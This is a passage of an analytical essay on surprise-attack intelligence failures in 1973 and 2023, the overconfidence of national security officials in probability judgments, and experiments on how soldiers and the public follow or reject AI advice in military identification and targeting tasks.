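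Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out its plan at least twice in 2022 and 2023, so the earlier activity may have been real preparation rather than a false alarm. If the previous year's SIM cards were meant for an attack that Hamas called off, the Shin Bet was wrong to treat them as a reason to dismiss the later preparations.

General Yaron Finkelman, who headed Southern Command that night, had foreseen this kind of mistake. In July 2022 he concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if Israel mistook the group's preparations for an exercise or for a reaction to a feared Israeli attack. Zitun cites the journalist Ronen Bergman's report that Finkelman used the same two explanations in a telephone assessment at about 3 a.m. on 7 October. Analysts had explained Egypt's and Syria's preparations in almost the same way in 1973.

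The day before the 2023 attack was completely quiet. Israeli intelligence did not flag this as suspicious, according to Zitun in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. Both a deterred enemy and one hiding plans for an attack would keep quiet, so the calm should have done little to reassure anyone.

### The barrier and what is known about AI

Israel had built a barrier on the Gaza border with an underground wall, a fence, cameras and sensors. The IDF found that the barrier created a false sense of security and led commanders to station fewer troops nearby. At the Paga outpost, Hamas began by striking the equipment that gathered intelligence, according to Ynet's *IDF probe*.

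This is good evidence that a military can rely too heavily on technology, but it is not evidence of automation bias in an officer reading an alert. Commanders decided over several years how many soldiers the barrier could replace. Human observers watched its cameras, and several of them raised the alarm.

The Media Line's *Who Is To Blame for October 7 Failures?* describes an unofficial civil inquiry that faulted commanders for relying on "technological surveillance" instead of human and visual monitoring. That term covers cameras, underground sensors and telephone interception, so the criticism is weak evidence about machine learning.

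The most specific claim about AI comes from Roni Numa, a retired general whom the IDF appointed to investigate its handling of Jericho Wall. He said he was amazed that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and its culture. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) presented this as an explanation of how reliance on technology caused the intelligence failure. Numa's concern is reasonable, because even an accurate transcript can lose a speaker's tone, and a reader without Arabic may not notice a mistranslated idiom. But his remark is evidence of what some officers believed about the software, not that it got a particular conversation wrong or caused Israel to miss a warning.

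No inquiry finding made public by November 2026 shows that anyone overruled an AI system's prediction of the 2023 attack, or that officers failed to act because such a system gave no warning.

### Four explanations for the failures

Fixed assumptions, deception, poor collection and organisational silence could all produce a surprise attack, but they should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
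|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumptions | Officers had good information and explained it away | They changed their estimate once the information reached them |
| Deception by the attacker | False signals also fooled people who did not share the assumption | Officers held the same view before the deception began |
| Poor collection | The decisive facts were missing from the files | The facts were on file |
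| Organisational silence | Warnings never reached people who would have acted on them | Senior officers received the warnings and did little |

Poor intelligence collection is the weakest explanation when taken alone. In November 2025 a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reported that IDF units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", as quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. Still, Israel knew much more about what Hamas could do than about what its leaders had decided. It had the attack plan but not the date, and it had missed the earlier occasions when Hamas nearly attacked. In 1973, by contrast, the Mossad had an agent who reported Egypt's intention.

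Egypt and Hamas both worked hard to deceive Israel. Two days before the 1973 war, at least 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Hamas sought a ceasefire in public while it prepared to invade. But in its own summary, the IDF wrote that Hamas's tactics "reinforced" a perception, which suggests that Israeli officers already held it. Hamas's deception also failed to persuade the people who thought Jericho Wall was a real operation.

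There is also firm evidence of organisational silence. Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, describes an intelligence officer who was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. Fifty years later, nobody briefed Halevi on the captured plan, and the IDF's inquiry found that military intelligence preferred harmony to debate. But silence cannot explain the failures that occurred even when information reached people with authority. In July 2022 Finkelman ordered preparations for a war based on Jericho Wall, and nothing came of the order. The red teams mostly failed to challenge the prevailing view, although that was their job.

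Fixed assumptions therefore explain the most about why the warnings were discounted, and silence made it less likely that anyone would correct them. Numa's emerging findings are consistent with this. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan that the belief in deterrence lasted through three chiefs of staff, and that Israel had the information but did not interpret it correctly.

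An investigator with access to the archives could test this further by comparing junior analysts' drafts with the versions sent to senior officers. If warnings are missing from the later versions, silence was more to blame than fixed assumptions, and the reverse is true if the warnings were passed on and senior officers still did not change their estimates.

### What case histories cannot show

Most of the public record on the 2023 attack comes from the IDF's investigations of itself. Ynet reports that Turgeman's committee reviewed 25 of these inquiries and judged nine reliable, 11 partial and five unfit to learn from. The inquiry into the night before the attack was one of the five, so the official evidence for the best-known part of the story is some of the weakest. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* that the IDF appointed Numa in December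 2025 because the first inquiries had also left out Jericho Wall.

Ten months later Numa's findings were still unpublished, according to a former head of one of the IDF's inquiry teams quoted in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*. He alleged a political motive but gave no proof. In November 2026 a bill for an independent state commission passed only a preliminary reading in Israel's parliament, by 65 votes to 50, as Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*. Helm (2026) quotes critics in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* who fear the delay will lead to lost evidence and confused testimony. The Agranat report took even longer to reach the public. The government opened it in 1995, with restrictions on intelligence matters, according to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat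 Commission" Report*.

Even a complete archive would not remove hindsight bias. The IDF counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the 2023 attack, but its investigators already knew which attack they were looking for. It has not published a count of equally alarming signs that were not followed by an attack. Similarly, a dissenting analyst who warned of invasion in September 2023 was right, but we do not know how many colleagues gave equally confident warnings of attacks that never came. Commanders who rightly ignored such warnings had little reason to record it.

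Historians also choose these cases because they ended in disaster. If nine in ten intelligence services held some rigid belief about their main adversary, about nine in ten surprised services would have held one even if such beliefs had no effect on surprise. To find out whether rigid beliefs make surprise more likely, researchers would have to compare failures with successes, such as the American prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A former American intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that although this prediction was right, governments saved their strongest measures until after the invasion. He blames this partly on incentives, because an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is shared.

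These incentives make it harder to identify any single bias from the record. A general who dismisses a report of an invasion may be trying to avoid a needless mobilisation rather than fitting the report to his beliefs. The red teams of September 2023 may have deferred to the prevailing view, or they may have examined the evidence honestly and agreed with that view.

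## How well national security officials judge uncertainty

Case histories mostly record judgments that went badly, so they cannot show how often officials are wrong or in which direction. To find that out, a researcher has to collect many judgments, including unremarkable ones, and compare them with the facts.

### A survey of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on the largest public collection of such judgments. Friedman worked with four colleges that train senior officers and officials: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Between 2015 and 2023, the colleges ran his online survey as part of their courses, and he gave participants feedback on their own biases in return. In most of the nineteen groups, more than 90 percent took part, so the results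 do not come only from people who enjoy such tests. In total, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments. About three-quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government.

Each survey asked respondents to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Questions of fact are a relevant test of judgement under uncertainty because an officer reading an alert faces one too. He has to decide how sure he is that the object on the screen is a missile.

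The officials were far too confident in their judgments. Statements that they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time (58 percent, according to the article's introduction). When they expressed certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and civilians did no better than soldiers.

Friedman compared the officials with two groups of non-officials. One was volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events. The other was 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one War College group.

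| Chance people gave | Officials: how often true | Good Judgment Project: how often true | Mechanical Turk: how often true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
| 95 percent | 62 percent | 85 percent | 55 percent |

The comparison with Mechanical Turk workers is fairer than the one with Good Judgment volunteers, who answered different and possibly easier questions. It suggests that a career in national security does little to reduce overconfidence.

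### The Brier score

Friedman measured each official's accuracy with the Brier score. For one judgment, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores indicate greater accuracy.

Suppose an official gives a 90 percent chance to each of 100 statements, and 57 are true. Each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her average is

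(57 × 0.01 + 43 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.354.

If she had answered 50 percent every time, she would have scored 0.25 on each statement, whether it was true or false. If she had answered 57 percent every time, her average would have been about 0.245. Her knowledge helped her score a little, but her overconfidence hurt it much more, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The officials' mean score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.250. They did have some knowledge, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. According to Friedman, 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

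Friedman's choice of questions could explain some of the overconfidence he found. Quiz writers may prefer surprising facts, which make sensible guessers look overconfident. He found similar results in virtually every subset of his questions, so a few trick questions probably didn't cause the pattern, but a preference for surprising facts could have affected the whole set. The size of the error is therefore less certain than its direction.

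The answer format mattered less. Some officials used American intelligence's standard probability phrases instead of numbers, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

### A bias towards "yes"

The officials also seemed more likely to believe false statements than to disbelieve true ones. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, an error of 33 points. Those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points.

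That might have been an accident of wording, so Friedman tested it by writing two opposite versions of each question and randomly choosing which one each official saw. For example, half of them estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements cannot both be true, so the two average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 percent for 244 of them.

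Friedman offers two possible reasons. People may find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them.

If the result carries over to warnings, officials asked whether a flagged attack is real will tend to overestimate the chance that it is. This is an inference, because Friedman's participants saw no warnings, from AI or any other source, and had no sensor data to check. The effect on a single answer was also fairly small, since the 10-point excess was the total for two versions, an average of five points each.

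Such a bias could also reduce alarm, because officials asked whether the same alert is false might overestimate that chance too. In 1973, Israeli analysts had in mind that Egypt was holding an exercise, and a readiness to accept that explanation would have made them less worried. The danger depends on which explanation people consider first, and when a screen labels a track "missile", the system's designers have already chosen that first explanation for the crew.

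Friedman therefore advises officials to divide the probability among several explanations instead of rating just one. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. He argues that they might have done better to weigh this from the start against other explanations, such as conventional rockets, which were the tubes' real purpose.

Some of his other advice could be dangerous in a command post. He suggests that officials who think something is unlikely should put its chances closer to 40 percent than to 10. This may work for questions like his paired ones, where about half of the statements are true, but attacks are much rarer. If an officer had correctly worked out that an alarm meant a 1 percent chance of attack, raising his estimate to 40 percent would make it 40 times too high.

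### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a simple remedy for overconfidence. He randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short text before the survey and 643 to go straight to the questions. The text explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed their results on a graph, and said that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it.

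Officials who read the text had a mean Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but even the officials who read the text did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the trained officials giving more cautious answers, which were on average 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 points for the others. More caution helps people who are overconfident, but it does not help an officer tell a real missile from a reflection.

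The officials took the survey only once, straight after reading the text, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts. The text may have served only as a reminder, with an effect that would wear off before the next crisis. Friedman adds that people on a course may be more open to such advice than they would be at work. Other researchers have tested longer courses, but this one takes few resources to run, which is a good reason to repeat it and test people again months later.

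### The record of real forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their own forecasts. The CIA reviewed many of its estimates in the 1950s, and *How Good Batting Average*, an article from the agency, reports that the number of these "validity studies" peaked at 28 in 1957. More recently, according to Friedman, American agencies have resisted collecting systematic data on accuracy because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group he surveyed said that feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

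The best record comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in a government unit made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the unit's reports included a numerical probability for each forecast. In one case, the analysts judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Experts from outside the unit later recorded what had happened.

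The mean Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning that the probabilities they gave were too close to 50 percent. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this underconfidence afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 13 percentage points to under 5. However, they chose the correction to fit these same forecasts, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

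The scores of 0.074 and 0.280 do not measure how much better the Canadian analysts were than Friedman's officials, because the two groups answered different questions. The analysts wrote their own forecasts about regions they knew well. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the forecasts that gave numerical probabilities because it was unclear whether they had come true, but including them with partial marks raised the mean score only to 0.090. Easy questions can also make people look underconfident, but Mandel and Barnes doubt that this was the main cause of the analysts' underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder forecasts.

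American records are less consistent. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' formal assessments. These judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts by American analysts on a range of subjects and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so other analysts had to estimate the probability each one implied, and their own opinions may have affected those estimates.

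Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, studied 105 reports from a four-week course for Dutch military analysts. The trainees followed a set procedure and used public sources to predict real events. Their mean Brier score was 0.185, and they were overconfident when they gave an event a chance of 50 percent or more. About a quarter of the reports gave the event a 50 percent chance, but only 28 percent of those events happened.

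| Study | Judgments | How people made them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 63,130 by officials from over forty countries | Quick survey answers | Strongly overconfident |
| Manger and van der Weide | 105 by Dutch trainees | Course reports that followed a set procedure | Overconfident at 50 percent and above |
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514 by Canadian analysts | Working reports that managers reviewed | Underconfident |
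| Miller | 199 in American estimates | Formal assessments | Overconfident at first, then better |
| Stastny and Lehner | 99 by American analysts | Written reports | Mixed, with poor calibration overall |

### Why quick answers and reviewed assessments may differ

Friedman's survey measured intuition. Participants had little reason to work hard on their answers and could not look anything up or ask a colleague. Analysts in the Canadian unit usually discussed their drafts with other experts and officials, and a manager reviewed their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes regard the results as more the work of an organisation than of one person.

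The Canadian analysts also had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers, whereas survey participants risked only a bad score. An analyst who fears blame for a confident mistake has a reason to say 75 percent when 90 would be more accurate. This would explain why the Canadians were most cautious about the most important questions. Friedman similarly suggests that organisations may curb their members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

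This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the studies differ in too many other ways. For example, the Canadians were specialists, while Friedman's officials answered questions about the whole world. Review also does not always help. A group whose members think alike can become more extreme, and the American reports were poorly calibrated even though they were formal products. A proper test would give the same questions to similar officials and randomly decide which answers go through review.

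Until someone does that, a reader of warnings needs to know where a probability came from. Friedman tells officials to assume that other people's advice is overconfident too. That assumption is sensible for a colleague's quick guess of 90 percent, but it would be a mistake for a forecast from the Canadian unit, because events it gave a 75 percent chance happened closer to 90 percent of the time. Readers who know this may already adjust for it, so an agency that starts correcting its own forecasts has to tell them, or they will repeat the correction.

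A watch crew with three minutes to judge an alert is more like Friedman's officials than the Canadian analysts, because nobody has time to review the crew's judgement at length. A president who gets a carefully worded assessment may also rely on his own quick impression of it. Crews do have the advantage of practice. Mandel and Barnes mention weather forecasters as very well calibrated experts, and forecasters soon learn whether it rained. Missile-warning crews also soon learn that an alarm was false, but they have never had a real nuclear attack to learn from.

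## When people follow or reject AI advice on a military task

The officials in Friedman's survey made their judgments alone. An officer reading an AI-driven warning has to decide which answer to believe when the machine's differs from her own. Researchers have tested thousands of members of the public and a few groups of soldiers in roughly this situation. Soldiers did not simply defer to machines in any of these experiments, but several of the experiments measured something narrower than the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" suggest.

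### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked people to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. Participants learned to tell them apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

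Participants then saw ten test pictures, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. The easier pictures showed enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, but the harder ones could be missing a whole feature.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, how well tested it was, and whether its answer was right. They described a well-tested adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" for the task, and a poorly tested one as "still undergoing testing". Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In a control condition, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

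The design therefore lets researchers separate trust in a machine from what a person already believed, which no inquiry into the Vincennes could do. But the random variation also meant that the advice was right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. Participants could not know this, so it was reasonable for them to switch when a system the researchers had described as well tested disagreed with them, even if the switch made their answer wrong.

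### When switching makes sense

Whether a person should give way depends on how good he is at the task. Suppose that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, and that a participant and his adviser make mistakes for unrelated reasons. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds that it is the adviser are

(adviser's chance of being right × participant's chance of being wrong) ÷ (adviser's chance of being wrong × participant's chance of being right).

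When a participant disagrees with the adviser, he should switch to the adviser's answer if he thinks the adviser is more accurate than he is. If the adviser is right 80 percent of the time and the participant 53 percent, the odds that the adviser is right when they disagree are (0.80 × 0.47) ÷ (0.20 × 0.53), or about 3.5 to 1. The adviser is right in 78 percent of their disagreements, so the participant should switch. If the participant is right 90 percent of the time, the adviser is right in only 31 percent of their disagreements, and the participant should keep his answer.

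The 53 percent in this example is the actual average from the practice rounds, where participants got 2.65 of the five pictures right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Most of them could barely do the task, so they had good reason to listen to almost anyone who claimed to have trained for it.

Their behaviour partly followed this logic. Participants who had got every practice picture wrong switched their answers after more than 25 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. People with perfect scores switched about 20 percent of the time when the algorithm was well tested and 16 percent when it was poorly tested. The well-tested human analyst was an exception, persuading people about 24 percent of the time regardless of their practice scores.

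### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

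To test this, they combined quiz answers, general familiarity with AI and practical experience into one index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the top. Separate curves for knowledge, familiarity and experience had a similar shape.

The rise and fall fits the theory, but the figures measure switching after any AI advice, right or wrong. A person who corrected a mistake because of good advice counts the same as one who abandoned a right answer because of bad advice. The curve therefore shows how easily AI advice swayed people, which is only indirect evidence of automation bias.

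The top of the curve is also based on very few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, and nobody scored above about 0.9 on an index that runs to 1. Based on the published coefficients, the chance of switching at a score of 0.9 is about 19 percent. The lower figure of 16 percent is for a perfect score, which no one achieved. Within the range of scores people actually achieved, those who knew the most about AI were about as hard to sway as those who knew nothing.

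Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence that knowledge of AI improves people's use of advice. Among participants who did badly when practicing the task, they looked at switches that changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Around 50 percent of these switches were improvements for people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. People who knew more about AI were apparently better at choosing when to follow advice, though these too were a small group.

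### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The comparison has become the main evidence that military training might protect against automation bias. It includes two easily confused sets of figures for how often people followed wrong AI advice. In the first, cadets did so in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In the second, the rates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Both sets come from the easier pictures, but they are calculated using different numbers of trials as the denominator.

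| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all trials | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Estimated share when the advice was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| The same, as a share of all trials | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

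The lower rates are shares of all trials, including the half or so in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher rates come from a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people will follow the system when it is wrong. The model's uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

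Even the higher rates understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because it can only mislead someone who starts with the right answer. If participants' first answers were as good as their practice scores, wrong advice misled cadets in about 10 percent of the cases where they had started out right, and members of the public in about 35 percent. Practice scores are only a rough guide, because the test had a time limit. The cadets did better on any reasonable assumption, but the comparison includes only 20 mistakes by cadets.

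### What the "algorithm aversion" figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was almost equally common among cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent), and far more common than automation bias in both groups. If that were right, a commander would have to worry much more about officers ignoring good warnings than about officers believing bad ones.

The aversion figures almost certainly include people who agreed with the AI all along. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, and counted a failure to follow correct advice as aversion. By this definition, someone who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, got the same answer from the AI and didn't change their own would count as averse.

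The article describes a filter that kept only trials where the AI contradicted the first answer. This should have removed such cases, but the number of trials suggests that the filter did not apply to this count. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and about 44 percent of those came with AI advice. That makes roughly 519 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 trials, compared with 1,592 in the analysis.

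If the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials, the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up 89 percent of those 258 trials. Cadets would then have started with the wrong answer on nearly nine in ten of these pictures and stuck to it, although they had got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. It is much more likely that they were right from the start in most of the 229 cases. If they had done as well as in practice, their first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of the 258 trials, so at most 23 percent of those trials could show real rejection. For the public, who averaged 52 percent in practice, the limit would be 48 percent.

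The similarity between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of how much either distrusts AI. The cadets could have been less averse to AI than the public, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, or equally stubborn when they were wrong. A fair measure would be how often people kept their first answer when it was wrong and the AI's was right. The researchers recorded the data needed to calculate this.

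Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. They also report that cadets switched after 6.5 percent of recommendations and the public after 11.6 percent, but their summary tables show 14 and 23 percent, and the article does not explain the difference. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures.

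### Why the cadets may have done better

Training may be one reason, since all West Point cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. The cadets also had more background in AI than the public, averaging 0.41 on the index against 0.25. They were more excited about AI than the public was, but less inclined to think it was more accurate than people.

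Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training made the difference, and there are several other possible explanations. One is that the cadets may have been better at recognising the aircraft. By the rule for switching, a person who is right 77 percent of the time should ignore an adviser they think is right 70 percent of the time, while a person who is right 52 percent of the time should follow it. This difference in skill alone could lead two groups with the same opinion of AI to behave very differently.

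The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. This is only partly reassuring, because skilled participants are less likely to give in to wrong advice but also start with more right answers that it could change. These two effects can cancel out and make skill look unimportant. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the model, which weakens the idea that AI education in particular protected the cadets.

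The public also took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to hundreds of millions of people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter because the aircraft task is the same and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the tools that appeared between the two surveys. People who have seen chatbots produce made-up facts may be slower to believe an algorithm, whether or not they have military experience.

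The cadets were also all at an American institution, while the public came from nine countries. Women made up 28 percent of the cadets, compared with 57 percent of the public. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. American students of the same age, tested in the same month, would make a better comparison group. The academy could isolate the effect of training by randomly choosing which cadets take the AI course first.

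Cadets switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from advisers described as well tested and 4.6 percent from those described as poorly tested, but whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. This result depends less on the comparison with the public. An officer ought to care about testing, but the cadets were responding to a description, and the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. An officer who reads a manufacturer's claim that its filter removes 80 percent of false tracks also has only a description to go on.

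### What senior officers say they would trust

The cadets had little experience and held no command. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented options whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

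Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI system against an enemy of similar strength. The officer then rated nine versions of the system from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions differed in nine ways, including the system's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, who regulated it and which other countries used it.

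Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Trust averaged 0.47 when deaths were at their highest level, 0.31 lower than when they were at their lowest. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted systems that shared control with people (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59), and they were especially wary of autonomous systems that carried out strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of an arms race makes officers trust AI more.

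Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, had earlier described service members as doubtful about the merits of working in teams with machines. The ratings are less negative than that, since average trust was above the midpoint for most features. These officers seem to have set conditions for trusting AI rather than objecting to it in general.

The experiment measured what officers said, and nobody had to act on a recommendation. Each description also included the number of civilians killed and the system's contribution to the mission, which an officer responding to a warning cannot know because he or she has to decide before anything has happened. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described a battlefield technology. He suggests that other researchers could write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

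One officer wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. That would be a poor standard for attack warning. If a sensor catches 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of peaceful days, its likelihood ratio is 19, meaning an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 19. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 beforehand, an alarm would raise it to only 16 percent. Officers who judge a warning system by its accuracy alone could trust it far more than they should.

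### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The largest experimental study with military personnel suggests that they distrust machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

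In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

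His criticism of the wider debate is fair. Legal and ethical writers often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends without question, and this experiment gives them a reason to check that assumption. But a preference for human advice is algorithm aversion only if the AI was more reliable than the human adviser. The preference also doesn't rule out automation bias, because participants could trust a machine less than a colleague and still trust it more than its accuracy warrants. To test for automation bias, researchers have to know when the advice is wrong and count how often people accept it, as Horowitz and Kahn did.

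More detail can also raise approval without improving judgment. If the AI has picked the wrong building, an officer who approves the strike because the display gave three plausible reasons has made a worse decision than one who distrusted it. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which would be a benefit. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

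The Israeli soldiers and the West Point cadets may have reacted differently because they faced different decisions. The cadets labelled a picture, and a machine might seem as good at that as a person. The Israelis decided whether to approve an attack that could kill civilians, and many people want a human to have vouched for the intelligence. Either group might behave differently in a real operation, with more targets waiting and a commander pressing them to work faster.

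Whether an AI shares a person's values may also matter. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a release from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, describes an October 2025 trial with British military medics. The medics first revealed their priorities in simulated mass-casualty scenes, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim. They then reviewed the decisions of an unseen "medic" and chose whether to delegate to it. The "medic" was an AI that the researchers had matched or mismatched to each person's priorities, and participants learned this only afterwards.

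Dstl's release gave no results, but the method could reveal selective trust, because it varies how much the adviser agrees with the person and hides that the adviser is a machine. A similar study of warning could give hawkish and cautious officers systems that raise the alarm more or less readily, and see which ones they are willing to rely on.

### False alarms, misses and silence

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two kinds of dependence on a warning system: compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on as normal while it is silent. The system's false alarms and misses might damage both kinds.

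False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that an alarm may mean nothing, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people learn to keep looking for themselves. In practice, one kind of error may reduce both. A crew worn out by false alarms may conclude that the whole system is bad and stop trusting its silence too. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) used a simulated task in which people had to prevent drone collisions to examine how the kinds of error a decision aid makes affect trust and dependence.

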